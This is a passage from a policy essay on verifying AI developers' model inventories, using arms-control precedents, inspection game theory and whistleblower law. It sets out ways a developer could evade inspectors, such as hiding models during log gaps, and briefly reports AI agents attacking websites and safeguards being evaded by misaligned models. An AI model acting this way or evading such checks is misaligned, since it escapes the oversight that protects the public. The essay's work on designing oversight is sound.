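In its May report, however, the OPCW still could not call the declaration accurate and complete. The new government did not run the program, so it has to learn about it from the same papers and witnesses as the inspectors. It also does not fully control the sites, as shown by the cylinders that went missing before the inspectors' January visit. A declaration can therefore stay wrong after the people who had a motive to conceal the program are gone. Similarly, a company that bought an AI developer might inherit a false inventory that none of its own staff could correct.

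### How to read a developer's amendments

An honest developer will also amend its inventory, probably often in the first year. The 90-day correction period suggested for the baseline would let it do so without penalty. After that, the inspectorate should record who discovered each omission. The developer's searches are probably working if it reports most omissions before anyone asks. But if almost every amendment follows an inspector's question, the inventory probably still omits models that inspectors haven't asked about.

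When two groups search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake:

Estimated total = (found by the developer × found by inspectors) / found by both

If the company's auditors find 12 omitted models and inspectors find 10, with 6 on both lists, the estimated total is 20. The two groups have found 16 between them, so about 4 probably remain. If only 2 models were on both lists, the estimate would be 60, and the groups would have found 20 of them.

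The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all omitted models are about equally easy to find. Deliberately hidden models are harder to find, so the estimate is useful for detecting careless omissions but is likely to be too low if the developer has hidden models. It would still give the inspectorate a reason to reject an amended declaration instead of waiting for the next correction. After a rejection, the developer should have to submit a new baseline and let inspectors examine the search that produced it.

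### Iran's lost continuity of knowledge

Syria's declaration was unreliable from the start, whereas the IAEA once had a good record of much of Iran's nuclear program and then lost it. Inspectors depend on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of declared items between inspections. Seals, cameras, logs and notifications help maintain it. For example, inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement of a container's contents as long as its seal is intact; otherwise they have to measure again.

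Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted additional monitoring and limits on its nuclear work in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in May 2018. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later, and on February 23, 2021, it stopped implementing them altogether, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

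Some of the IAEA's cameras kept recording for more than a year under a temporary arrangement, but Iran did not let the agency see the recordings. Iran removed the equipment in June 2022. The IAEA says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran made.

Until June 13, 2025, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium. That day Israel began 12 days of strikes on Iran, which the United States joined on June 22. The agency stopped its inspections because of the strikes and then withdrew its staff.

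On the day the strikes began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, a short step from the 90 percent typical of weapons. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. A year later, the agency could say nothing about the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

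| Item | When the IAEA last verified it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge manufacturing | February 2021 | The IAEA cannot restore the missing record |
| Stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent | Between May 17 and June 12, 2025 | Size and location unknown |
| Enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Exact location unknown |
| Bushehr power plant | September 2026 | Inspections continue |

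Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the strikes started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was among the targets. In February 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex there that had held enriched uranium, but it couldn't tell from satellite images what the vehicles carried.

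Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on how to resume inspections. In a November resolution, the agency's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement dead. Iran's foreign minister blamed the resolution, but the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the deal void and had taken no steps to implement it.

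The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of further attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By then inspectors had not seen Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent for 17 months, though IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting the following week.

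Iran's fear of giving away targets has some basis, since the strikes began a day after it declared a new plant. But that fear doesn't fully explain inspectors' limited access. Thirteen of Iran's 22 declared facilities were unharmed in June 2025, yet in the quarter before its June 2026 report, the IAEA got into only the three at Bushehr.

### A gap in a developer's logs

At an AI developer, logs of what its chips ran and where its files went would mostly take the place of seals and cameras. If the logs stopped, the inspectorate would have an accurate inventory up to that moment and no record of what followed. The longer the gap, the more the developer could do unrecorded. The table uses the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

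| What the developer could do unseen | Time needed | What inspectors might find later |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a two-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection | 27 minutes | Nothing in the original file |
| Fine-tune a trillion-weight model on 20 million tokens, using 100 chips | 50 minutes | A new file, if it is still there |
| Train a model at the EU threshold, using all the chips | 2.9 days | New files and heavy electricity use |
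| Train a model at the American threshold, using all the chips | 29 days | The same, on a larger scale |

Short gaps in logs can add up, because a developer can save a checkpoint, stop training and resume in the next gap. Logs that covered 99 percent of a year would leave 3.65 days unrecorded, enough time for about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the EU threshold.

Some of this knowledge would be easier to recover than it was in Iran. Inspectors returning after a gap could hash every declared file and establish within hours which ones were unchanged. They could also use the utility's electricity bills to estimate the most training that could have taken place. But as with Iran's centrifuges, nobody would have a reliable count of how many copies the developer had made, and examining the original would not help.

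The Iranian cameras also suggest that the host shouldn't hold the only copy of the records, because those records are then useful only while the host cooperates. The hourly log hashes described earlier would date the gap to within an hour, but a hash doesn't contain the log. The developer should also send encrypted copies of the logs to an independent custodian, who could release them under agreed conditions.

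Logs will sometimes fail for innocent reasons, such as a power cut or a software fault. Inspectors should act on a gap without waiting for the developer to prove it was innocent. A gap of more than an hour could trigger a check of file transfers and network equipment, and a gap of more than a day could trigger a new count of all models at the affected site. Until that work was finished, the inspectorate would describe the inventory as verified only up to the start of the gap. The developer is responsible for restoring access even if it did not cause the outage.

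### New START's suspension and expiry

New START inspections stopped during the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia barred inspectors from its bases, saying that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that Russia was violating the treaty.

President Vladimir Putin announced on February 21, 2023, that Russia was suspending its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States. The treaty let either side withdraw on three months' notice but had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers and still announce missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but it stopped supplying data on its forces. The United States withheld its own detailed data that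 March and ended most of its notifications in June.

In May 2023 the United States published its own total of 1,419 deployed warheads, hoping that Russia would do the same, but Russia did not. The United States could still count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on a particular missile. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The inspection system would have given American officials much better grounds for saying whether it had.

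In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did too, but he did not offer inspections or data. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, ending the legal duty to exchange data, although the exchange itself had stopped three years earlier. The 1988 agreement requires each side to notify the other before launching a strategic ballistic missile, but not to disclose how many missiles it has or how many warheads they carry.

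Access to AI developers is easier to end. METR works inside Anthropic because the company lets it, and Anthropic dropped one planned check while the work was under way. Krawec notes that voluntary reporting on AI would depend on companies' continued willingness, and suggests that they may volunteer information to avoid stricter regulation. If so, they would have less reason to continue once stricter regulation seemed less likely.

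Withdrawal would also reduce other states' knowledge of AI models more than it reduced their knowledge of Russia's arsenal. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes cooperative verification, in which both sides take part, from methods such as satellite imagery and espionage that a state can use without the other's help. It describes the latter as of limited use for AI, because one state cannot reliably use them to learn in detail what another's computers are doing. A satellite can show that a data center exists, and perhaps how much power it draws, but not which models are in it.

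An inventory of AI models would also go out of date quickly. Russia's missiles stay in service for decades, so a list from 2022 was still useful in 2025. Major AI releases come about 110 days apart, so if a company withdrew from the regime, its last inventory could be missing its best model within four months.

A rule for AI could soften the effect of withdrawal by requiring three months' notice, as New START did, with monitoring until the last day. Without that monitoring, the developer with 100,000 chips could use the 90 days to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the American threshold. The rule could also require a developer to file a final inventory when it leaves. The inspectorate would keep its hashes and logs, so a developer that came back could not change its account of the past without detection. The rule should treat suspension in the same way as withdrawal,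 or a developer could avoid the notice period by calling its withdrawal a suspension.

A law can prevent a developer from leaving a declaration regime at will, but it can't prevent the developer's home government from withdrawing from an international agreement. If the government withdrew, foreign inspectors would lose access even if the developer were willing to let them in.

### Noticing a violation and acting on it

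Many of these failures were not failures of detection. Inspectors noticed that something was wrong years before governments did much about it.

| Case | When the problem was known | Main formal response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | From 2014, when the OPCW began listing problems | The members suspended Syria's vote and other rights in April 2021 | The declaration was still incomplete in May 2026 |
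| Iran | From 2019, when it failed to answer questions about undeclared sites | The IAEA's board found it in breach in June 2025 | Strikes began the next day, and inspectors lost access |
| New START | From August 2022, when Russia barred inspectors | The United States found a violation in January 2023, then withheld data | Both sides knew less about each other |

Inspectors in Syria had samples, inconsistent statements and a list of open questions, but too few governments agreed on what to do, so more sensitive instruments would not have shortened the seven years. The United States bombed Syria in 2017 and 2018, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) recounts, but it was responding to sarin and chlorine attacks rather than to the false declaration, and the strikes did not lead Syria to correct it. Similarly, the IAEA found North Korea in breach 13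 years before its first nuclear test, and the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile five years before leaving the INF Treaty over it.

Inspectors in Iraq could not confirm that it had banned weapons, and governments went to war without that confirmation. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, had told the Security Council that weapons were "unaccounted for," which meant only that the records did not match. Officials who wanted to act treated this as evidence that the weapons existed. An AI inspectorate's reports should distinguish mismatched records from evidence of undeclared models, for example by listing separately the models it has found, the records that disagree, and the places it has been unable to check.

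The responses also had drawbacks. Withholding American data from Russia gave it less reason to return to the exchange, and the board's resolution on Iran gave that country a pretext to end the Cairo agreement. Syria's case shows that penalties can be too rigid as well as too slow. Syria was to regain its rights only after meeting every demand from 2020, which might have taken the new government many years. The OPCW's members loosened that condition in November 2025 and restored Syria's vote the following July, citing a "significant change in circumstances," according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

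For AI models, a slow decision could be as bad as none. At one major release every 110 days, a developer would release about 23 new models in the seven years that the OPCW's members took to suspend Syria's rights. The challenge timetable proposed earlier gives a developer ten days to explain a discrepancy. The rules should also set a deadline for the regulator, perhaps another 30 days to accept the explanation, order a new baseline or refer the case to a court. If the regulator missed that deadline, the declaration should automatically lose its verified status. Otherwise, a regulator unwilling to accuse a developer could keep the declaration verified by doing nothing.

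## Why a developer would declare truthfully

Even a regulator that acts promptly and has good inspectors will miss some false declarations, so whether a developer tells the truth also depends on what it could gain by lying and what it would lose if caught.

### The inspection game

Arms control researchers study this problem with game theory. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking whether another party obeys a rule it may have an interest in breaking. Ideally, the analysis finds a way of inspecting that makes obedience the better choice for that party.

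The simplest version gives the same rule that Cankaya borrowed from cryptography. If a false declaration brings a gain G, which the developer keeps even if caught, and inspectors have a chance p of catching the lie and imposing a penalty F, lying does not pay when:

p × F > G

California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. If F is that amount and p is 73 percent, the chance of finding at least one false entry in the earlier sampling example, the expected penalty is $730,000, so the fine deters only lies worth less than that. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $730,000 in less than 13 hours, and a few months' secret lead over competitors could be worth far more. At the same odds, a European fine of €300 million would deter lies worth up to €219 million.

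A missing model is harder to find than a false entry. If inspectors had only a 5 percent chance of finding it, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain from leaving it out to deter a developer from doing so. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage and disclose their risks while government bodies verify their claims. Ziosi expects the state to need stronger means of evaluation. Without inspections, the chance of detection under SB 53 depends mostly on insiders coming forward and on accidental discovery.

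A regulator could deter more profitable lies if it could also take away the gain. The developer would then profit only from undetected lies, so the condition would become p × F > (1 − p) × G, and the same $1 million fine would deter gains of up to $2.7 million. A court could confiscate profits or order a company to stop using a model, but it could not take back what researchers had learned from the model.

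The timing of inspections also matters, because a developer gains more the longer a lie lasts. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) analyses a year with one surprise inspection, at the end of the first, second or third quarter, and a final check that always finds a violation. The inspector's best plan is to choose those three dates with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, respectively. A violation then lasts at most 11/6 (about 1.8) quarters on average before it is detected, whenever it starts, so the penalty must exceed about 1.8 quarters' gain to deter lying. If the inspection always came at the end of the first quarter, a developer could start lying the next day and continue for three quarters. If the surprise inspection had only a 73 percent chance of finding the lie, the penalty would have to exceed about 2.2 quarters' gain.

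Avenhaus and Krieger point out that inspectors can often estimate gains and penalties only roughly. In this example they need neither estimate, because the same probabilities work best whether or not the penalty is large enough to deter.

An inspectorate can also announce in advance how likely it is to inspect and keep to those probabilities, whereas a developer planning to cheat cannot credibly commit to its own. In the model in *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016), the inspected party complies with such an inspector as long as inspections remain. Under the quota of three short-notice inspections suggested earlier, a developer would know after the third that no more would come until the new year, so the regulator should keep the right to make a fourth.

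### Losses beyond the fine

A developer caught lying would lose more than the fine. If L stands for all its other losses, lying does not pay when:

p × (F + L) > G

Lost government contracts may be the easiest of these losses to price. If a developer would pay the $1 million fine and also lose a contract worth $20 million a quarter for two years, a 73 percent chance of detection would make its expected loss about $118 million instead of $730,000. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports on an October bill that would direct the US secretary of defense to set new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, and these could include an inventory. But a government that relied on a developer's models might hesitate to cancel the contract.

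Personal liability would put executives at risk of prison for signing a false declaration, while most of the gain from a hidden model would go to shareholders. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires chief executives to certify their companies' financial reports, and willfully certifying a false one carries up to 20 years in prison. Under the baseline proposed earlier, an employee signs each entry, but nobody signs for a missing entry, so the chief executive should certify that the list is complete.

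Damage to reputation is harder to predict. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures build trust partly because outsiders can check later claims against them. One proven lie would cast doubt on a developer's other disclosures. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two other advocates for whistleblowers (2026) refuse to take OpenAI's word because of how the company disclosed its incidents. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. According to the commentary, OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Chief executive Sam Altman said, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Customers may care less than advocates do about how a company discloses incidents, so reputation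 is probably the least dependable deterrent.

An honest developer also benefits from being believed. For example, if it wants rivals to hold back, they need to be confident that it is holding back too. But a liar whom nobody has caught gets the same benefit, so the benefit deters lying only to the extent that inspectors are likely to find the lie. Honest developers therefore have their own reason to want thorough inspections.

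Repeated inspections let a regulator treat past offenders more strictly. Many firms obey regulations even when audits are rare and fines are low. One theory is that they want to stay out of a group that regulators inspect more often and fine more heavily. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in a laboratory, participants responded to the threat less sharply than the theory predicts. A regulator could still inspect a developer monthly for a year if it had left a model out of its declaration, but shouldn't expect that threat to make up for a trivial fine.

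### How long insiders keep a secret

Employees can raise the chance that a false declaration is detected, because a frontier model takes many people to build. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI publicly named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini. Data center technicians, suppliers and finance staff might also notice an undeclared project.

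Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a formula for how quickly such secrets come out. If N people know a secret and each has a probability q of revealing it in a year, the chance that it comes out within t years is:

P = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ])

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people talks in a given year. The formula uses this as a constant rate of leaks to give the chance of at least one leak over the whole period.

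Grimes estimated q from three secrets that insiders exposed. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, comes from the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The highest, about 245 in a million, comes from flawed forensic work at the FBI. The table applies both rates to a hidden model.

| People who know | Within a year, at the PRISM rate | Within a year, at the FBI rate | Within three years, at the FBI rate |
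|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 287 | 0.1% | 6.6% | 18% |
| 1,254 | 0.5% | 23% | 55% |

A secret is fairly safe among five researchers but may not last among more than a thousand people. Yet even a team the size of GPT-4's has only a 6.6 percent chance of being exposed by an insider. If insiders were the only source of detection, the penalty for a false declaration would have to be about 15 times the gain to deter it.

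These estimates are rough. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency knew about PRISM, which probably makes the estimated leak rate per person too low. But all three secrets eventually came out, and a sample that included secrets nobody ever revealed would give lower rates.

A more basic weakness is that the formula treats each person's decision as independent, even though colleagues share managers, lawyers, stock options and beliefs about whether secrecy is justified. If half of all companies had staff so loyal that nobody would ever talk, the 55 percent in the table would fall to 27 percent, and adding more people could not raise it above 50 percent. One person's decision to speak up may also encourage others to do the same.

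Timing also favors a developer that hides a model. The model may be valuable for only a few months, so a leak two years later would come too late to stop its use. The leak could still lead to punishment if the law allowed enough time to bring a case.

People who know about a model may not know that it is missing from a confidential declaration. Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees the entries related to their own work. The developer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office secured by the inspectorate, where they could read those entries on a supervised computer and talk in private. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the developer could not tell who had reported something.

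As AI takes over more research, fewer people may need to know about a hidden model. Baker and colleagues expect that managers and data center staff will still be involved, and suggest training AI agents to report violations. A developer could train that behavior out, but the people who did so would know about the violation.

### Protection and rewards for whistleblowers

US law gives these employees limited protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Federal protections for private employees mostly apply to particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws outside New York protect only reports that someone broke the law. SB 53 protects some warnings about lawful conduct, but only if the danger is catastrophic. Late amendments also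 narrowed which employees it covers, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

In the European Union, people can complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the Act's whistleblower protections build on the EU's general whistleblower directive. These protections may not help an employee who reports an unreleased model, because it is unclear whether the Act covers such models.

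A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. An employee who reported an apparently harmless model left out of the developer's inventory might still not be protected. A law that made false inventories illegal would largely solve this, because the employee would then be reporting a violation.

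Formal protection may not be enough to persuade people to speak up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he would not sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

More recently, OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The company called this a "breach of trust," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers deny that they went beyond their jobs, and Koch notes that one had been a contact for evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Whoever is right, their former colleagues may now be more careful about talking to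 evaluators. An inventory law should state which information employees may give inspectors, so that a company could not call sharing it a leak.

Experience in finance suggests that rewarding whistleblowers helps. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the fines their information leads to. Baker and colleagues cite awards of $600 million in 2023, which implies fines of between $2 billion and $6 billion. Insiders clearly expose a lot of fraud, but nobody knows what share of all fraud they expose.

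The cases Grimes studied show how slow exposure can be. In the Tuskegee study, US health officials continued to leave Black men with syphilis untreated for about 25 years after penicillin became available. From 1992 to 1997, Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI about faulty forensic work there, but the public learned of it only in 1998.

A similar reward would be too small under California's current fines, because 30% of $1 million is $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo stood to lose. But 10% of a €300 million fine would be €30 million. Rewards that large might attract false accusations, so a regulator should pay only after confirming the report independently.

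Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective, whereas Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. The more cautious view seems right for a secret model fine-tuned by a small group. Mills found that employees talk about unreleased models, but an anonymous remark to a reporter gives a regulator little to act on. A regulator may also disbelieve an insider who tells the truth, as happened when Hussein Kamel said Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

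### How a company differs from a state

Most of the parties that made declarations in arms control were states, which could refuse an inspection and accept the diplomatic consequences. A court can order a company such as an AI developer to hand over records, and it can freeze the company's assets or jail an executive who defies the order.

A developer's employees are also freer than a state's. Kamel had to flee to Jordan to reveal what he knew, but an AI researcher can resign and join a competitor or a regulator. One of Ziosi's co-authors has since moved to the California office that receives developers' risk summaries, and another has moved to Anthropic. Such moves spread knowledge that a state could keep secret, but they also create conflicts of interest.

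A company can move its work abroad more easily than a state can move a weapons program. A developer could quickly send a model to a foreign data center and rent chips there, but moving 100,000 chips would be much slower and more visible. A court can order a parent company to produce records it controls in another country, but local law may forbid the company to comply. Regulators therefore need agreements with the countries that host the largest data centers.

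A developer's own government might also shield it from prosecution. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures while the companies sought to keep their federal contracts. Officials may learn more about internal models through such cooperation, but it gives foreign governments no way to check what those officials learn. If a government decided that a hidden model served national security, it could decline to prosecute, and the fine would no longer deter false declarations. Foreign governments would then have to deal with the developer as if it were part of a state, without most of the legal advantages of dealing with a company.

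### The case against mandatory inventories

An inventory would slow developers down less than licensing would, because a developer can report a new model without waiting for permission. A rule that made developers wait for approval before training or using a model could cause serious delays. Baker and colleagues accept that verification without proper limits could hinder innovation, but the paperwork for an inventory should be modest. If each of the 15 finished models in the earlier example took an engineer a week to document, the first declaration would take 15 weeks of one person's time. Inspections would take more time than the paperwork.

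Theft is a more serious risk. If a regulator held every developer's inventory, a single break-in could expose them all. Charnock and colleagues add that details of safeguards could help attackers or misaligned models evade those safeguards. A regulator could reduce this risk by storing only the root of each developer's hash tree and reading the entries on the developer's premises. The law would then have to treat a refusal to show an entry as a violation, because the regulator would have no copy.

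Disclosure is meant to make AI development safer, but it could also speed up the race between developers. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer revealed it was shifting much of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Confidential reporting would largely avoid this. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that an honest report of highly autonomous models could bring unwelcome scrutiny. This gives a developer another reason to lie, so a regulator that wants honest reports should not punish a company merely for declaring such a model.

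The last objection is that inventories would benefit rivals who declare nothing. Within one country, this is a reason to make inventories mandatory, since a voluntary scheme would burden only the developers who chose to take part. The objection is stronger between countries. Baker and colleagues describe American lobbyists warning that strict rules would "hand America's AI edge to China," and Chinese commentators saying that the greatest threat to security is failing to develop.

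An inventory of models doesn't limit what a company may train. A developer that declared its models to its own regulator would still have all of them, and a foreign competitor would gain little as long as the list stayed secret. The developer would be at a much greater disadvantage if it also agreed to limit its AI development, because a rival with a hidden model could then overtake it. A government could therefore require confidential inventories from its own developers now, and wait to share them or accept limits until other countries allowed comparable checks.
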